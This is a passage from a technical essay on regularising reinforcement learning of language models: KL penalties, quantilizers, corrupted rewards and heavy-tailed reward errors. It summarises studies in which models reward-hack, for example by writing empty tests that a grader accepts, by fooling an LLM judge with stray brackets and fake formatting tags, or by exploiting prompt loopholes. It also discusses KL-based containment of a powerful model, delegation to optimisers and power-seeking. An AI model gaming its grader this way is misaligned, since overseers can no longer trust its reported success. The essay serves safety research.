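Their other bound limits the gain from M comparisons to at most σ · √(2 ln(1 + 2pM)), where p is the share of all possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The divergence worth allowing therefore grows only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, and ten times as many comparisons justify about 2.3 more nats. Aouad and colleagues tested the law with a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model and up to 300,000 comparisons, and it explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the results. They used best-of-n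 and a direct reweighting of the default policy's responses, so the law remains untested for reinforcement learning, where the gold curve has a different shape.

### Why some reasoning recipes drop the penalty

Lambert describes the KL penalty as the most popular form of regularisation in RLHF as of 2026. Developers are more divided over using it for reasoning models, which they train on mathematics and programming problems with rewards from a verifier, often a program that checks the answer. According to *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026), the developers of the open models GLM-4.5 and Olmo 3 left the penalty out to let the model move further from its starting point, while the Kimi team kept it to stabilise training. DAPO, an open training recipe from 2025, also omits the penalty. Its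 developers argue that a model learning to write long chains of reasoning has to diverge a good deal from the original.

One argument for dropping the KL penalty is that it is less needed when the reward is hard to exploit. A checker that compares a final number with the known answer is harder to exploit than a learned model of human preferences. The penalty also requires extra computation, because a second model has to score every text, and it can slow learning.

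Even without the penalty, training can favour policies close to the default. Lambert describes work by Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, who found that reinforcement learning on the model's own outputs tends to reach, among the policies that solve a new task, one close to the original. KL(π0‖π), measured on the new task, predicted how much the model forgot of its earlier abilities, with an R² of 0.96. This is a reason to monitor divergence even when training doesn't penalise it. The finding provides little evidence about reward hacking, since a policy can keep all its old skills and still cheat.

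*Ignore the KL Penalty!* (2025) proposes multiplying each token's penalty by a measure of the default policy's certainty about that token. The penalty applies in full when certainty is high and shrinks when it is low, which gives the model more room to explore. This method outperformed the ordinary penalty when small models learned to add numbers longer than those in their earlier training. It has the same problem that Rudner and colleagues found in robotics, because a default policy can be confidently wrong in unfamiliar situations.

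### Suppressing reward hacking in 2026

An experiment in *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, October 2026) shows how a KL penalty can affect training when the grader is flawed. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, on programming problems. The grader ran a test function that the model was allowed to define itself and gave full reward if the function finished without an error, so an empty test earned as much as a correct solution. The researchers counted a response as hacking if it defined such a test and its solution was wrong.

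Before training, the model never hacked in evaluation. After training without a KL penalty, it hacked in 49.8% of responses, and in 53.6% under an instruction that explicitly forbade hacking. A penalty with weight 0.05 on divergence from the starting model reduced hacking to zero under all four instructions tested, but accuracy stayed within 3 points of the starting model's. Under the training instruction, accuracy was 38.0% before training, 45.4% after training without the penalty, and 40.7% after training with it.

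The loss of accuracy is less certain than the fall in hacking. The 45.4% figure has a spread of 6.3 points between runs, and when the model had no special instruction, training without the penalty did not improve accuracy, so there was no gain for the penalty to remove. But the penalised model's accuracy improved little in any setting, which suggests that the penalty prevented hacking mainly by keeping the model from changing.

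Zhao and colleagues' own remedy also uses a KL penalty. The model is rewarded for its work under an instruction that describes it as a programmer, but the penalty applies to what it writes without such an instruction. With the same weight of 0.05, hacking fell to 0.2% or less, and accuracy was 44.2% under the training instruction. The researchers suggest that the penalty makes the hack less likely in every context, so the model seldom tries it during training and the reward seldom reinforces it. If that is right, the method depends on the default policy rarely hacking to begin with.

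In February 2026, Ackermann and colleagues compared the KL penalty with gradient regularisation, which subtracts a multiple of the squared length of the training gradient from the objective. This steers training towards flat regions, where small changes to the model's parameters barely alter its reward. The reasoning is that true quality changes gradually between similar answers, so a proxy reward that jumps between near-identical answers is probably wrong there.

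The tests covered general instructions, scored by how often GPT-4.1 Nano preferred the model's answer to a reference answer, and school mathematics, scored by the percentage of correct answers. A rule checked the mathematics answers during training in one version of the task, and a small language model judged them in the other.

| Task and model size | No regularisation | KL penalty | Gradient regularisation |
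|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions, 0.5B | 12.8% | 16.9% | 18.5% |
| Instructions, 1.5B | 21.7% | 27.6% | 29.2% |
| Instructions, 3B | 44.2% | 52.8% | 59.2% |
| Mathematics, rule, 0.5B | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |
| Mathematics, rule, 1.5B | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |
| Mathematics, judge, 0.5B | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| Mathematics, judge, 1.5B | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |

The results for mathematics largely support the developers who dropped the penalty only for rule-based rewards. The penalty lowered accuracy or left it about the same when a rule determined the reward. When a judge determined it instead, the larger model's accuracy fell from 37.5% before training to 1.9% after training without regularisation, and the penalty prevented this drop. Models trained without regularisation in these experiments had learned to fool the judge with stray brackets and invented formatting tags.

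The instruction results are also some evidence against the claim that the penalty merely imitates early stopping. Ackermann and colleagues stopped all of those runs early, based on win rate during training, and the penalised models still did better. This may be because their algorithm, unlike the PPO setup behind that claim, has no built-in limit on each update.

Gradient regularisation beat the KL penalty in every row, but its justification has gaps. The proof assumes continuous actions drawn from a normal distribution, whereas a language model chooses among discrete tokens. Ackermann and colleagues also acknowledge that a reward error can be broad and flat, in which case the method could lead the model towards it.

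In a preliminary workshop paper from May 2026, *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, Deng, Huang and colleagues found a case where a KL penalty didn't prevent reward hacking. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems with a loophole in the prompt, and every method they compared included a KL penalty with a weight of only 0.001. With ordinary training, the model was exploiting the loophole within about 50 steps. Its true reward peaked at 0.51, then fell to 0.19 by the end of one pass through the data and to zero by the end of the second. With gradient regularisation, the true reward was 0.39 after one pass but also zero after two.

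Deng and colleagues kept the true reward above 0.5 by restricting updates to directions estimated from a short period of supervised training on clean data. This method requires examples known to be free of the loophole. Since they didn't vary the KL weight, their experiment shows only that a very small penalty doesn't protect against the loophole.

### When the reference moves

Training can also periodically replace the reference model with the current model, which resets the KL penalty to zero. Ackermann and colleagues tested these resets on summarising Reddit posts, using a large reward model as the true judge. For a model with 1 billion parameters, the share of summaries rated above a reference summary rose from 62.2% with a fixed reference model to 78.1% with resets. The share also rose for two of the other three models and was about the same for the last (82.0% against 82.5%).

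A reset gives up any limit on total drift. Suppose a policy is a bell curve with fixed standard deviation σ, and each round of training moves its centre by δ in the same direction. The formula for two bell curves of equal variance gives each round a cost of

c = δ² / (2σ²).

After K rounds the centre has moved by Kδ, so the divergence from the original policy is

(Kδ)² / (2σ²) = K² · c.

If 100 rounds of training each move the policy 0.01 nats in the same direction, the per-round divergences sum to 1 nat, but the policy ends 100 nats from where it started, because total divergence grows with the square of the number of rounds. If each move were at right angles to all the earlier ones, the total would be only 1 nat, and if the moves cancelled out it would be zero. Quadratic growth is expected when a constant reward pushes the policy the same way every round. Gao and colleagues found that,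 with no KL penalty, divergence from the starting model grew approximately with the square of the number of training steps.

For policies that choose among separate options, the drift has another exact form. Each round multiplies the current probabilities by exp(reward/β), so i rounds produce the same policy as a single round with weight β/i. In the three-plan example, one round at β = 5 leaves exploitation at 0.7%. If the default is reset to the current policy after every round, exploitation rises to 5%, 27%, 73% and 95% over the next four. No round moves the policy more than 0.45 nats from its current default, and the five divergences sum to 0.95 nats. The final policy is nevertheless 6.36 nats from the original default, a drift that a monitor tracking only the penalty would miss.

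Ackermann and colleagues derived the same equivalence and then tested it. If resets were only an indirect way of lowering β, a weaker fixed penalty should have matched their results, but no weight the researchers tried did. They attribute the difference to the path training takes, in which the gradient shrinks late in each round and the model settles in flatter regions. Their result concerns quality as measured by a good judge and doesn't show that the model stays near the original.

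Updating the reference is safer if the reward model is updated too. Ziegler and colleagues kept collecting comparisons of the current model's outputs during training. On one summarisation task, labellers preferred the resulting model to one trained on a fixed set of comparisons 71% of the time. Gao and colleagues estimated from their fitted curve that collecting new labels in each of k rounds raises the final gold score by B · d · ln k, assuming that √KL adds up across rounds and the constants stay the same. They expected the formula to stop holding for very short rounds.

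### Natural text and bad plans

One argument on AI-safety forums is that the KL penalty mostly constrains individual sentences and does little to constrain the model's plans. It prevents gibberish and, at a high enough weight, forces the model to write natural English, but the model could still produce paragraphs of human-sounding reasoning that end in a decision to cheat.

This argument gets some support from how the penalty adds up over steps. A stylistic habit that adds 0.05 nats per token adds 50 nats over a thousand tokens, whereas a plan that the default follows once in a thousand times adds only 6.9 nats, provided the model then carries it out as the default would. Gao and colleagues make the related point that a tiny, well-aimed change can alter behaviour substantially while keeping the KL divergence small.

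The penalty also constrains a model's plans. Grouping texts by the plan they follow cannot increase the divergence between two policies, so the divergence over plans is never greater than the divergence over texts. If the default hacks once in a thousand times, a model with a total budget of 1 nat can hack at most 22% of the time. If the default hacks once in a million times, the limit is about 10%. A budget of 8 nats, the target in some of Ziegler and colleagues' runs, sets no limit in the first case. Whether the budget covers a whole text or each token therefore matters a good deal.

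Forum writers on the other side argue that a reward can reinforce only what the model has tried, and that a model that stays close to human-like behaviour will rarely try a strange scheme that earns reward after many unlikely actions in a row. The programming experiment fits this view, since the untrained model never used the empty test in evaluation, and with a moderate penalty it still didn't after training.

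The remaining difficulty is penalising bad plans without also penalising useful changes in wording. In *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025) argue that penalties on token probabilities restrict the model too much. They instead measure how far responses depart from the default's in a compressed representation inside the reward model, trained to keep only what predicts human preference. Responses that GPT-4 had identified as reward hacking lay far from the default's responses in this representation, while the trained model's normal responses lay close. The proposed penalty grows with this distance, so a rephrased answer could differ greatly in token probabilities and still receive little penalty. But the representation is learned from the same preference data as the reward, so a plan that labellers would not have recognised as harmful may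 not lie far from the default's responses.

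## Quantilizers and the cap on how much likelier an action may become

### What a small divergence guarantees about outcomes

A KL limit on what a model writes also limits what can happen as a result. Suppose the policy chooses an action a, and the environment turns it into an outcome o with probability P(o | a). As with whole trajectories, the environment's probabilities cancel, so the divergence over pairs (a, o) equals the divergence over actions. Recording only the outcome merges some of these pairs, and merging can never increase a KL divergence. So

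KL(outcomes under π ‖ outcomes under π0) ≤ KL(π ‖ π0).

This is the data-processing inequality, and its two sides can differ a lot. For example, the maintenance robot that taps its valve three times diverges sharply from the default in its actions but not at all in its outcomes.

In a 2024 post, *To limit impact limit KL divergence*, Bostock proposed using the inequality to contain a powerful model of unknown safety. The model runs alongside a weaker one that its operators trust. A program blends the two models' probabilities for the next token, moving towards the powerful model only as far as a fixed KL limit allows.

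The resulting guarantee is weak for rare catastrophes. Suppose the default causes a catastrophe with probability p and the agent does so with probability x. Sorting outcomes into "catastrophe" and "everything else" gives, for a limit of K nats,

x · ln(x/p) + (1 − x) · ln[(1 − x)/(1 − p)] ≤ K.

If p is one in a million, a limit of 1 nat still allows x to reach about 9.5%, and a limit of 10 nats allows about 76%. An agent can reach these figures if some plan reliably causes the catastrophe. Under the 1-nat limit, it carries out the plan about 9.5% of the time and otherwise behaves like the default.

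Making the default safer barely helps. If it causes a catastrophe once in a billion times, the probability of catastrophe permitted by a 1-nat divergence falls only to 5.9%, because the limit depends on the logarithm of p. Bostock concludes that security measures that work against the weaker model may fail against the stronger one. He adds that the permitted risk grows in proportion to the divergence, while reward may grow more slowly. With normally distributed scores, for instance, the achievable gain grows only with the square root of the divergence.

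A reader of the post suggested a hard cut-off instead. The unknown model would choose only among the safe model's most likely actions, those that together make up 98% of its probability. The reader argued that this would rule out any fatal action that the safe model never gives more than a 1% chance. But that depends on the safe model concentrating its probability on a few actions. If it gives 200 actions a 0.5% chance each, 196 of them remain after the cut, and the unknown model can take any one of those every time.

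### Taking the best share of the default's actions

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), had already proposed the quantilizer, an agent that limits how much more likely each action may become. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes it as a compromise between a person and a maximiser, because it picks at random from the best few per cent of the actions a person might take.

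To build one, sort the actions from highest to lowest proxy reward and go down the list until the default's probabilities add up to a chosen fraction q. The quantilizer picks from this group in the default's own proportions:

π_q(a) = π0(a)/q for actions in the group, and 0 for all others.

If only part of the last action's probability fits into the group, the quantilizer gives that action the leftover probability, which is less than π0(a)/q. So for every action

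π_q(a) ≤ π0(a)/q.

Now let h(a) be any harm that the proxy reward misses, with h(a) never negative. Then

E[h] under the quantilizer = Σ π_q(a) · h(a) ≤ (1/q) · Σ π0(a) · h(a) = (1/q) · E[h] under the default.

Picking from the top 10% therefore causes at most ten times the default's expected harm, and picking from the top 1% at most a hundred times. The designers don't need to know what the harm is or which actions cause it.

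Taylor also proved that no other rule earns more proxy reward with the same guarantee. *When to use quantilization* explains why. If a policy makes one action t times as likely as the default does, and all the hidden harm lies in that action, expected harm rises by a factor of t. A guarantee of 1/q therefore requires that no action become more than 1/q times as likely as under the default. Within that limit, a policy earns the most proxy reward by making the actions with the highest proxy reward as likely as allowed and dropping the rest, as a quantilizer does.

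### Limiting an average and limiting every ratio

A quantilizer with q = 1/e, about 37%, has a KL divergence of 1 nat, provided the cut does not split an action. It can raise a one-in-a-million risk to at most 2.7 in a million, whereas the 1-nat KL limit allowed the risk to rise to 9.5%.

| Divergence (nats) | q | Highest risk under a KL limit | Highest risk under the quantilizer |
|---|---|---|---|
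| 0.1 | 90% | 1.2% | 1.1 in a million |
| 1 | 37% | 9.5% | 2.7 in a million |
| 5 | 0.67% | 41% | 148 in a million |
| 10 | 0.0045% | 76% | 2.2% |

KL divergence is an average of log ratios, so an agent can keep it low overall while making one action far more likely. The agent that causes a catastrophe 9.5% of the time makes it 95,000 times likelier, a log ratio of 11.5 nats. Multiplied by 9.5%, that contributes about 1.1 nats, and the slightly lower probability of everything else brings the total back to 1. Every action the quantilizer takes has a log ratio of exactly 1, so no action can exceed that ratio. The chi-squared divergence lies in between, since a limit of 1 on it would allow a risk of about 0.1%.

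In the three-plan example, the default policy leaves the task undone 89.9% of the time, does it properly 10% of the time and exploits the scoring flaw 0.1% of the time. Exploiting the flaw earns the highest proxy reward, followed by doing the task properly.

| q | Undone | Done properly | Exploited | Average true reward | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 79.8% | 20.0% | 0.2% | 0.20 | 0.04 |
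| 0.1 | 0% | 99.0% | 1.0% | 0.98 | 2.29 |
| 0.01 | 0% | 90.0% | 10.0% | 0.80 | 2.44 |
| 0.002 | 0% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 0.00 | 3.91 |
| 0.001 | 0% | 0% | 100% | −1.00 | 6.91 |

The KL-penalised agent does the task properly at most 13.7% of the time, whatever the penalty weight. The quantilizer with q = 0.1 does so 99% of the time. A KL-penalised agent with the same divergence as the quantilizer, 2.29 nats, exploits the flaw 43% of the time.

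The quantilizer does better because it uses the proxy reward only to rank the plans, so raising the reward for exploitation from 10 to 1,000 would change nothing in the table. The designers must still know roughly how often the default policy does good work, much as they would need to know what score good work earns to set a ceiling on the reward. If they choose q = 0.001, the agent always cheats.

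A KL penalty can also cap the ratios, under conditions that designers can check. If the proxy reward stays within a range of width R, the best penalised policy makes no action more than exp(R/β) times as likely as it is under the default policy. In the three-plan example R is 10, so the cap is 7.4 at β = 5 and about 22,000 at β = 1. The cap applies to the exact optimum for a fixed β, and a budget for the total divergence gives no such cap. In long tasks, R is the range of the whole return, which can be very wide.

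Best-of-n sampling comes close to quantilizing and is easy to run. It can return an action only if it draws that action at least once in n attempts, so it makes no action more than n times likelier. Best-of-10 therefore has the same cap as a quantilizer with q = 0.1, but it performs less well in the three-plan example, where it does the task properly 65% of the time and exploits the flaw 1% of the time. At n = 60,000, the largest value in Gao and colleagues' overoptimisation results, the cap rules out very little.

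### Corrupted rewards

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, studied agents that sometimes observe the wrong reward. In one of their examples, a house robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, which then registers the maximum reward. They first proved that every agent can do badly if nothing is assumed about which rewards are wrong. The robot, for example, cannot tell whether the faulty reading is the one for showering or the one for baking cakes.

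They then assumed that only a small share c of the states are corrupt and that good states are common. More exactly, rewards run from 0 to 1, and for any threshold δ, at least a share 1 − δ of the states have a reward of δ or more. The agent can also reach every state and stay there. Their version of the quantilizer explores everywhere, picks a state at random from those with an observed reward of at least δ, and remains in it. The chance of having picked a corrupt state is at most c/(1 − δ), so the average true reward is at least

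δ · (1 − c/(1 − δ)).

The best threshold is δ = 1 − √c, which makes this (1 − √c)². If 0.1% of the states are corrupt, the agent loses at most about 0.06 of the maximum reward. An ordinary reward-maximiser can lose nearly all of it under the same assumptions.

Everitt and colleagues tested the agents on a grid of 25 tiles. One corrupt tile showed a reward of 1 but had a true reward of 0. One, two or four goal tiles were worth 0.9, and empty tiles were worth 0.1. They ran each agent 100 times for a million steps. Q-learning is a standard reward-maximising algorithm, and the softmax version picks actions with probabilities that rise with their estimated value. The figures are average true rewards.

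| Goal tiles | Q-learning | Softmax | Quantilizer, δ = 0.2 | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.38 | 0.13 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.77 |

An agent that picked evenly among the goal tiles and the corrupt tile would average 0.45, 0.60 and 0.72 with one, two and four goals. The results for two and four goals are close to these values, but those for one goal fall short, especially at δ = 0.8, the theoretically recommended threshold for this grid. The observed reward there was 0.98, so the agent must have spent nearly all its time on the corrupt tile. The results also vary widely, with standard deviations between 0.18 and 0.45. A quantilizer that draws the corrupt tile stays on it for the rest of the run, so the guarantee covers only the average over many runs, not each individual run.

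Everitt and colleagues also give an example in which softmax fails however random it is. One action leads to a good state, and all the others lead to a corrupt state that looks slightly better. With many actions, most random choices end in the corrupt state. Their quantilizer does better because it picks between the two states with equal probability, so it reaches the good one half the time. A quantilizer with a uniform default over actions would fail just as softmax does, because that default already leads to the corrupt state nearly all the time.

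In most tasks an agent can't stay in one rewarding state, so it has to choose among whole policies. Sampling from the best policies doesn't help if they all collect their reward from the same corrupt state. Everitt and colleagues therefore require the candidate policies to draw their reward from separate sets of states. They call the resulting algorithm impractical because it has to evaluate every possible policy.

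### Human demonstrations and specification gaming

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, uses human demonstrations as the default. He writes the true reward as U + I, where U is the proxy and I is everything the designers left out. He assumes that I averages at least −k over the demonstrations, because people may forget to mention a danger but mostly avoid it when they do the task themselves.

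If I is never positive, the quantilizer's true reward is at least its average proxy reward minus k/q. A smaller q raises both the average proxy reward and the possible loss, k/q. When the proxy reward hardly varies among the demonstrations, plain imitation (q = 1) gives the best guarantee.

The guarantee depends on the direction of the proxy's errors. If hidden losses are limited and hidden benefits are not, either imitation or full optimisation has a better guarantee than any quantilizer in between. If both are unlimited, only exact imitation has any guarantee, because the demonstrations might contain a huge hidden harm and a huge hidden benefit that cancel on average, and a quantilizer could make the harm more likely while dropping the benefit.

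Carey tested the method on three tasks with deliberately misleading proxies.

- In Mountain Car, a car has to reach a finish line quickly, but the proxy rewarded its position to the right. Carey played 901 games himself to provide the demonstrations.
- In Hopper, a one-legged robot has to move forward without falling, but the proxy rewarded leaning forward at the ankle. There were 3,835 demonstrations.
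- In Video Pinball, the proxy was the game score, and the true reward subtracted a penalty for trapping the ball between two bumpers, where it bounces and scores indefinitely. The demonstrations came from 380 games in a public dataset.

The quantilizers were neural networks trained to imitate the top fraction q of demonstrations, ranked by proxy reward, with q ranging from 0.5 down to 0.01. Carey compared them with an imitator trained on all the demonstrations and with reinforcement-learning agents trained on the proxy. The reinforcement-learning agents gamed the proxy in every task: the car stayed on the right-hand hill, the robot leaned forward and fell over, and the pinball agent trapped the ball. The quantilizers earned more true reward than these agents in all three tasks.

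The quantilizers had mixed results compared with plain imitation. In Hopper, the quantilizer with q = 0.01 did much better than the imitator, but those with larger q were not much better. In Mountain Car and Video Pinball, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than the imitator. The guarantee applied only in Video Pinball, where the hidden part of the reward could never be positive. Carey notes that his quantilizers only approximated the ideal, because they learned from a sample of behaviour. Selecting the best behaviour also leaves less data to learn from, since the best eighth of the pinball games is fewer than 50 games. The experiments support quantilizing as an alternative to optimising a bad proxy, but give only limited evidence that it improves on imitating people.

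### Where the trusted default comes from

*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares quantilizing to picking an apple at random from a large heap that contains one rotten apple. The person picking has to trust the heap as a whole, but not any particular apple. Designers therefore still have to find a trustworthy default policy, estimate how much harm its actions would cause and decide how much risk to accept. Lowering q increases the risk but seems to improve performance until a failure, which may be sudden. In the three-plan table, for example, the true reward is 0.98 at q = 0.1 but −1 at q = 0.001.

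The default also determines whether the quantilizer hands its task to a more dangerous agent. A common objection to agents that settle for "good enough" is that building a maximiser is good enough for almost any task. MIRI replies that a quantilizer will seldom do this if its default treats such delegation as bizarre. *Embedded Agency* is less optimistic, arguing that a quantilizer has no particular reason to make its successors quantilizers too. The cap settles part of this dispute, because the agent delegates at most 1/q times as often as the default. That limit is reassuring if the default almost never builds optimisers, but much less so if the default was learned from software engineers, who write and run optimisation programs as part of their job.

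In a reply to a reader of Forethought's newsletter, a proponent of risk-averse AI said that how to train a quantilizer is an open problem. Best-of-n sampling avoids training, but it needs a default model that can be sampled n times for every decision.

### Many choices in a row

The cap of 1/q applies to a single choice, so over T steps a sequence of actions can become up to (1/q)^T times more likely. Suppose a catastrophe requires six steps in a row, each of which the default takes one time in ten. Under the default, it happens once in a million attempts. A quantilizer that applies q = 0.1 separately at each step can make each one ten times more likely, and if the proxy ranks those steps highest, it will take all six every time. According to MIRI's summary, Taylor showed that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games.

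The factor of 1/q can compound only when harm depends on a sequence of choices. If each day's harm depends only on that day's action, and the agent faces the same situations as it would under the default policy, total harm is still at most 1/q times the default's total.

Designers can restore the full guarantee by quantilizing once, over complete plans, but this leaves little room for improvement in a long task. If the default acts carefully half the time at each of a hundred decisions, the best 10% of its episodes contain about 59 careful actions on average, compared with 50 across all its episodes. A quantilizer with q = 0.5 at each step would act carefully all hundred times, but its worst-case factor would be 2^100.

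When the harm is a sum of penalties attached to individual states, one compromise is to cap the share of time the agent spends in each state, relative to the share under the default policy. If the environment is fully known, linear programming can efficiently find the best policy under this cap.

### The cost in performance

The cap applies equally to success and harm. If the default solves a problem once in a thousand attempts, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 solves it at most 1% of the time. Solving it half the time would require q = 0.002 or less, which allows harm to rise 500-fold. Quantilizing is therefore best suited to tasks at which the default already succeeds fairly often.

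Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) considers limiting how hard a system optimises when it acts. This could prevent failures that overseers never detect in training. But DeepMind's researchers expect "a significant performance cost", because the limits restrict all of the agent's planning and not just the dangerous part, and they do not expect the safety benefits to justify this loss. They add that refined versions might keep the safety benefits while losing much less performance. Taylor separately suggested one refinement, "targeted-impact" quantilization, which requires low impact only within a specified domain.

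### Power-seeking under mild optimisation

An agent that keeps its options open can pursue many different goals, so most reward functions favour staying alive and gathering resources. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli (2022) proved that agents whose decisions can be "retargeted" have this tendency even if they are not maximisers. Suppose each goal that makes the agent prefer the outcomes in a small set A has n rearrangements that make it prefer the outcomes in a larger set B, and no two of these starting goals share a rearrangement. Then at least n times as many goals favour B as favour A.

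They illustrate this with the video game Pac-Man. The player can die at once or survive to eat either a cherry or an apple. If a reward function ranks death first, swapping death's reward with either fruit's gives a function that favours survival. Twice as many functions therefore favour survival as favour death.

Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), classes quantilizers as retargetable decision rules, using a default that gives every outcome equal probability. In the Pac-Man case with q = 0.5, the quantilizer takes its top-ranked outcome with probability 2/3 and its second-ranked outcome with probability 1/3. Survival is more likely than death under four of the six possible rankings of the outcomes, the same proportion as for a maximiser.

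This conflicts less than it might seem with MIRI's claim that quantilizers are less likely to seize resources. The theorem is about how many goals favour the larger set, and by that measure even an agent that ignores its goal and picks outcomes at random tends to seek power. In the Pac-Man example, an agent following a uniform default over outcomes survives two times in three, and so does the quantilizer, averaged over the six rankings. If the default is instead learned from people who seize control of resources once in a million decisions, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 making a single choice does so with a probability of at most 1 in 100,000, whatever its goal.

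A KL-penalised agent with a uniform default over actions has another reason to seek favourable positions, since its soft value is higher in states where mistakes lose little reward. Spare resources and freedom from interference often keep that loss small, so the penalty may encourage the agent to acquire them even when a pure maximiser with the same reward would have no use for them.

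## Heavy-tailed reward errors and the KL penalty

Under a KL penalty, an agent can exploit rare scoring errors as cheaply as it can cause rare catastrophes, and if those errors have no upper limit, neither does the reward it can collect from them. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, worked out when this happens. They write the proxy reward as

U = V + X,

where V is the true utility (what earlier examples called the true reward) and X is the error. The outcome turns on how quickly large errors become rare under the default policy.

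### Light and heavy tails

The tail of a distribution is the probability of a value above t, considered as t grows. The distribution is heavy-tailed if that probability shrinks more slowly than every exponential, meaning that

exp(s·t) · P(X > t) → ∞ for every s > 0,

and light-tailed otherwise. A bell curve has a light tail: values more than ten standard deviations above the mean turn up about once in 10^23 draws. If the chance of an error above t is t^(−2), the tail is heavy. An error ten times as large is then only a hundred times rarer, however large the errors already are.

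Kwa and colleagues prove that if the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the default policy and has a finite mean, then for any reward target, however high, and any KL limit, however small, some policy exceeds the target while staying within the limit. They also show that if the true utility is light-tailed, its mean approaches the default policy's as the KL divergence goes to zero. Neither result assumes that error and utility are independent. Together, they imply that policies can get arbitrarily high proxy reward with almost no KL divergence and almost no gain in utility. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law, the adage that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure.

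### Two thousand points for 0.02 nats

Suppose errors are never below 1 and the chance of one above t is t^(−2). The default makes an error above one million once in 10^12 attempts. A new policy raises that chance to 0.001 and otherwise behaves like the default. Outcomes worth more than a million, taken one time in a thousand, add at least 1,000 to the expected reward. The real figure is about 2,000, because errors above a million average two million. The divergence is

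0.001 · ln(0.001/10^(−12)) + 0.999 · ln(0.999/(1 − 10^(−12))) ≈ 0.0207 − 0.0010 ≈ 0.02 nats.

A policy that targets larger errors gains more reward per nat of divergence. In the table, each policy raises the chance of an error above T to 1/√T. The last column assumes that true utility is normally distributed and applies Aouad and colleagues' bound of √(2K) standard deviations on the gain in utility at a divergence of K nats.

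| T | Default's chance | New chance | Gain in proxy reward | KL (nats) | Largest possible change in utility (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^4 | 10^(−8) | 1% | 200 | 0.13 | 0.51 |
| 10^6 | 10^(−12) | 0.1% | 2,000 | 0.020 | 0.20 |
| 10^8 | 10^(−16) | 0.01% | 20,000 | 0.0027 | 0.07 |
| 10^10 | 10^(−20) | 0.001% | 200,000 | 0.0003 | 0.03 |

No penalty weight fixes this. At β = 1,000, the policy in the second row gains 2,000 in reward and incurs a penalty of only 20. The policies in the rows below it have even higher penalised rewards, so the penalised objective has no maximum. With an exponential tail, where the chance of an error above t is e^(−t), moving probability 0.001 onto errors above a million would add about 1,000 nats to the divergence. The logarithm of the default's probability then falls as fast as the reward rises, so the penalty grows in proportion to the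 reward.

The construction also works for language models because adding a token to a text has only one possible result and the reward depends only on the finished text. One can multiply the probability of every text whose reward exceeds the threshold T by one factor and the probability of every other text by another, then compute the next-token probabilities from the resulting distribution.

"Catastrophic" here means only that the optimisation achieves nothing. In the last column, losses of utility are limited as well as gains, but the limit on losses disappears if true utility is heavy-tailed too. Kwa and colleagues note in their May 2024 forum post, *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, that utility could then go to minus infinity at an arbitrarily small divergence.

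### When loosening the penalty helps

The paper's positive theorem needs more assumptions. Error and utility must be independent and both light-tailed, utility must have no upper limit, and the proxy reward must have a continuous distribution. Under these assumptions, the average utility of the best penalised policy grows without limit as β falls to zero.

The best policy multiplies the default's probabilities by exp(U/β), which equals exp(V/β) · exp(X/β). If the utility V and the error X are independent under the default, they therefore remain independent under the best policy, and V has the same distribution as if the reward had contained no error. For example, suppose V and X are independent and normally distributed, with variances 1 and 4. The best policy then raises average utility by 1/β and average error by 4/β, so four fifths of the apparent improvement is false, but halving β still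 doubles the real gain. The argument requires the average of exp(U/β) under the default to be finite for every β. Exponential tails count as light, but they violate this condition when β is small enough, so the theorem needs somewhat thinner tails than its wording suggests.

Kwa and colleagues concede that real reward models probably violate independence, and they show that a weaker assumption won't do. Let utility follow a standard bell curve, and let the error have variance 4 when utility lies between −1 and 1 and be zero elsewhere. The error is light-tailed and averages zero at every level of utility. But very high proxy scores now come almost entirely from the noisy middle range, so average utility never gets past 1 however hard one selects. (The paper gives the limit as 0, but it is 1, since within that range higher utility still helps an outcome to score well.)

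Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop independence altogether and study what happens when one keeps only outcomes whose proxy score exceeds a threshold m. If utility and error are jointly normal with variances a and b and covariance c, average utility approaches

m · (a + c)/(a + b + 2c).

It therefore keeps rising with the threshold, provided utility varies more than the error does. When the error varies more, selecting for the proxy can lower utility even if every tail is thin. For example, a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5 give a multiplier of −0.25. A KL-penalised agent has the same problem, because its best policy shifts average utility by (a + c)/β, which is −0.5/β in this example. Kwa and colleagues suspect that this sort of dependence between utility and error caused the falling gold scores that Gao and colleagues measured.

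When reward errors are heavy-tailed and depend on utility, optimising the reward can lower utility. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) call Goodhart's law weak when over-optimising is useless for the goal and strong when it is harmful. Majka and El-Mhamdi construct an example of the strong form, in which large errors tend to accompany low utility and hard selection drives utility to its minimum. Selecting that hard takes the agent far from the default policy, so the example doesn't contradict the result that utility barely changes when the KL divergence is tiny.

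### Whether training would find such a policy

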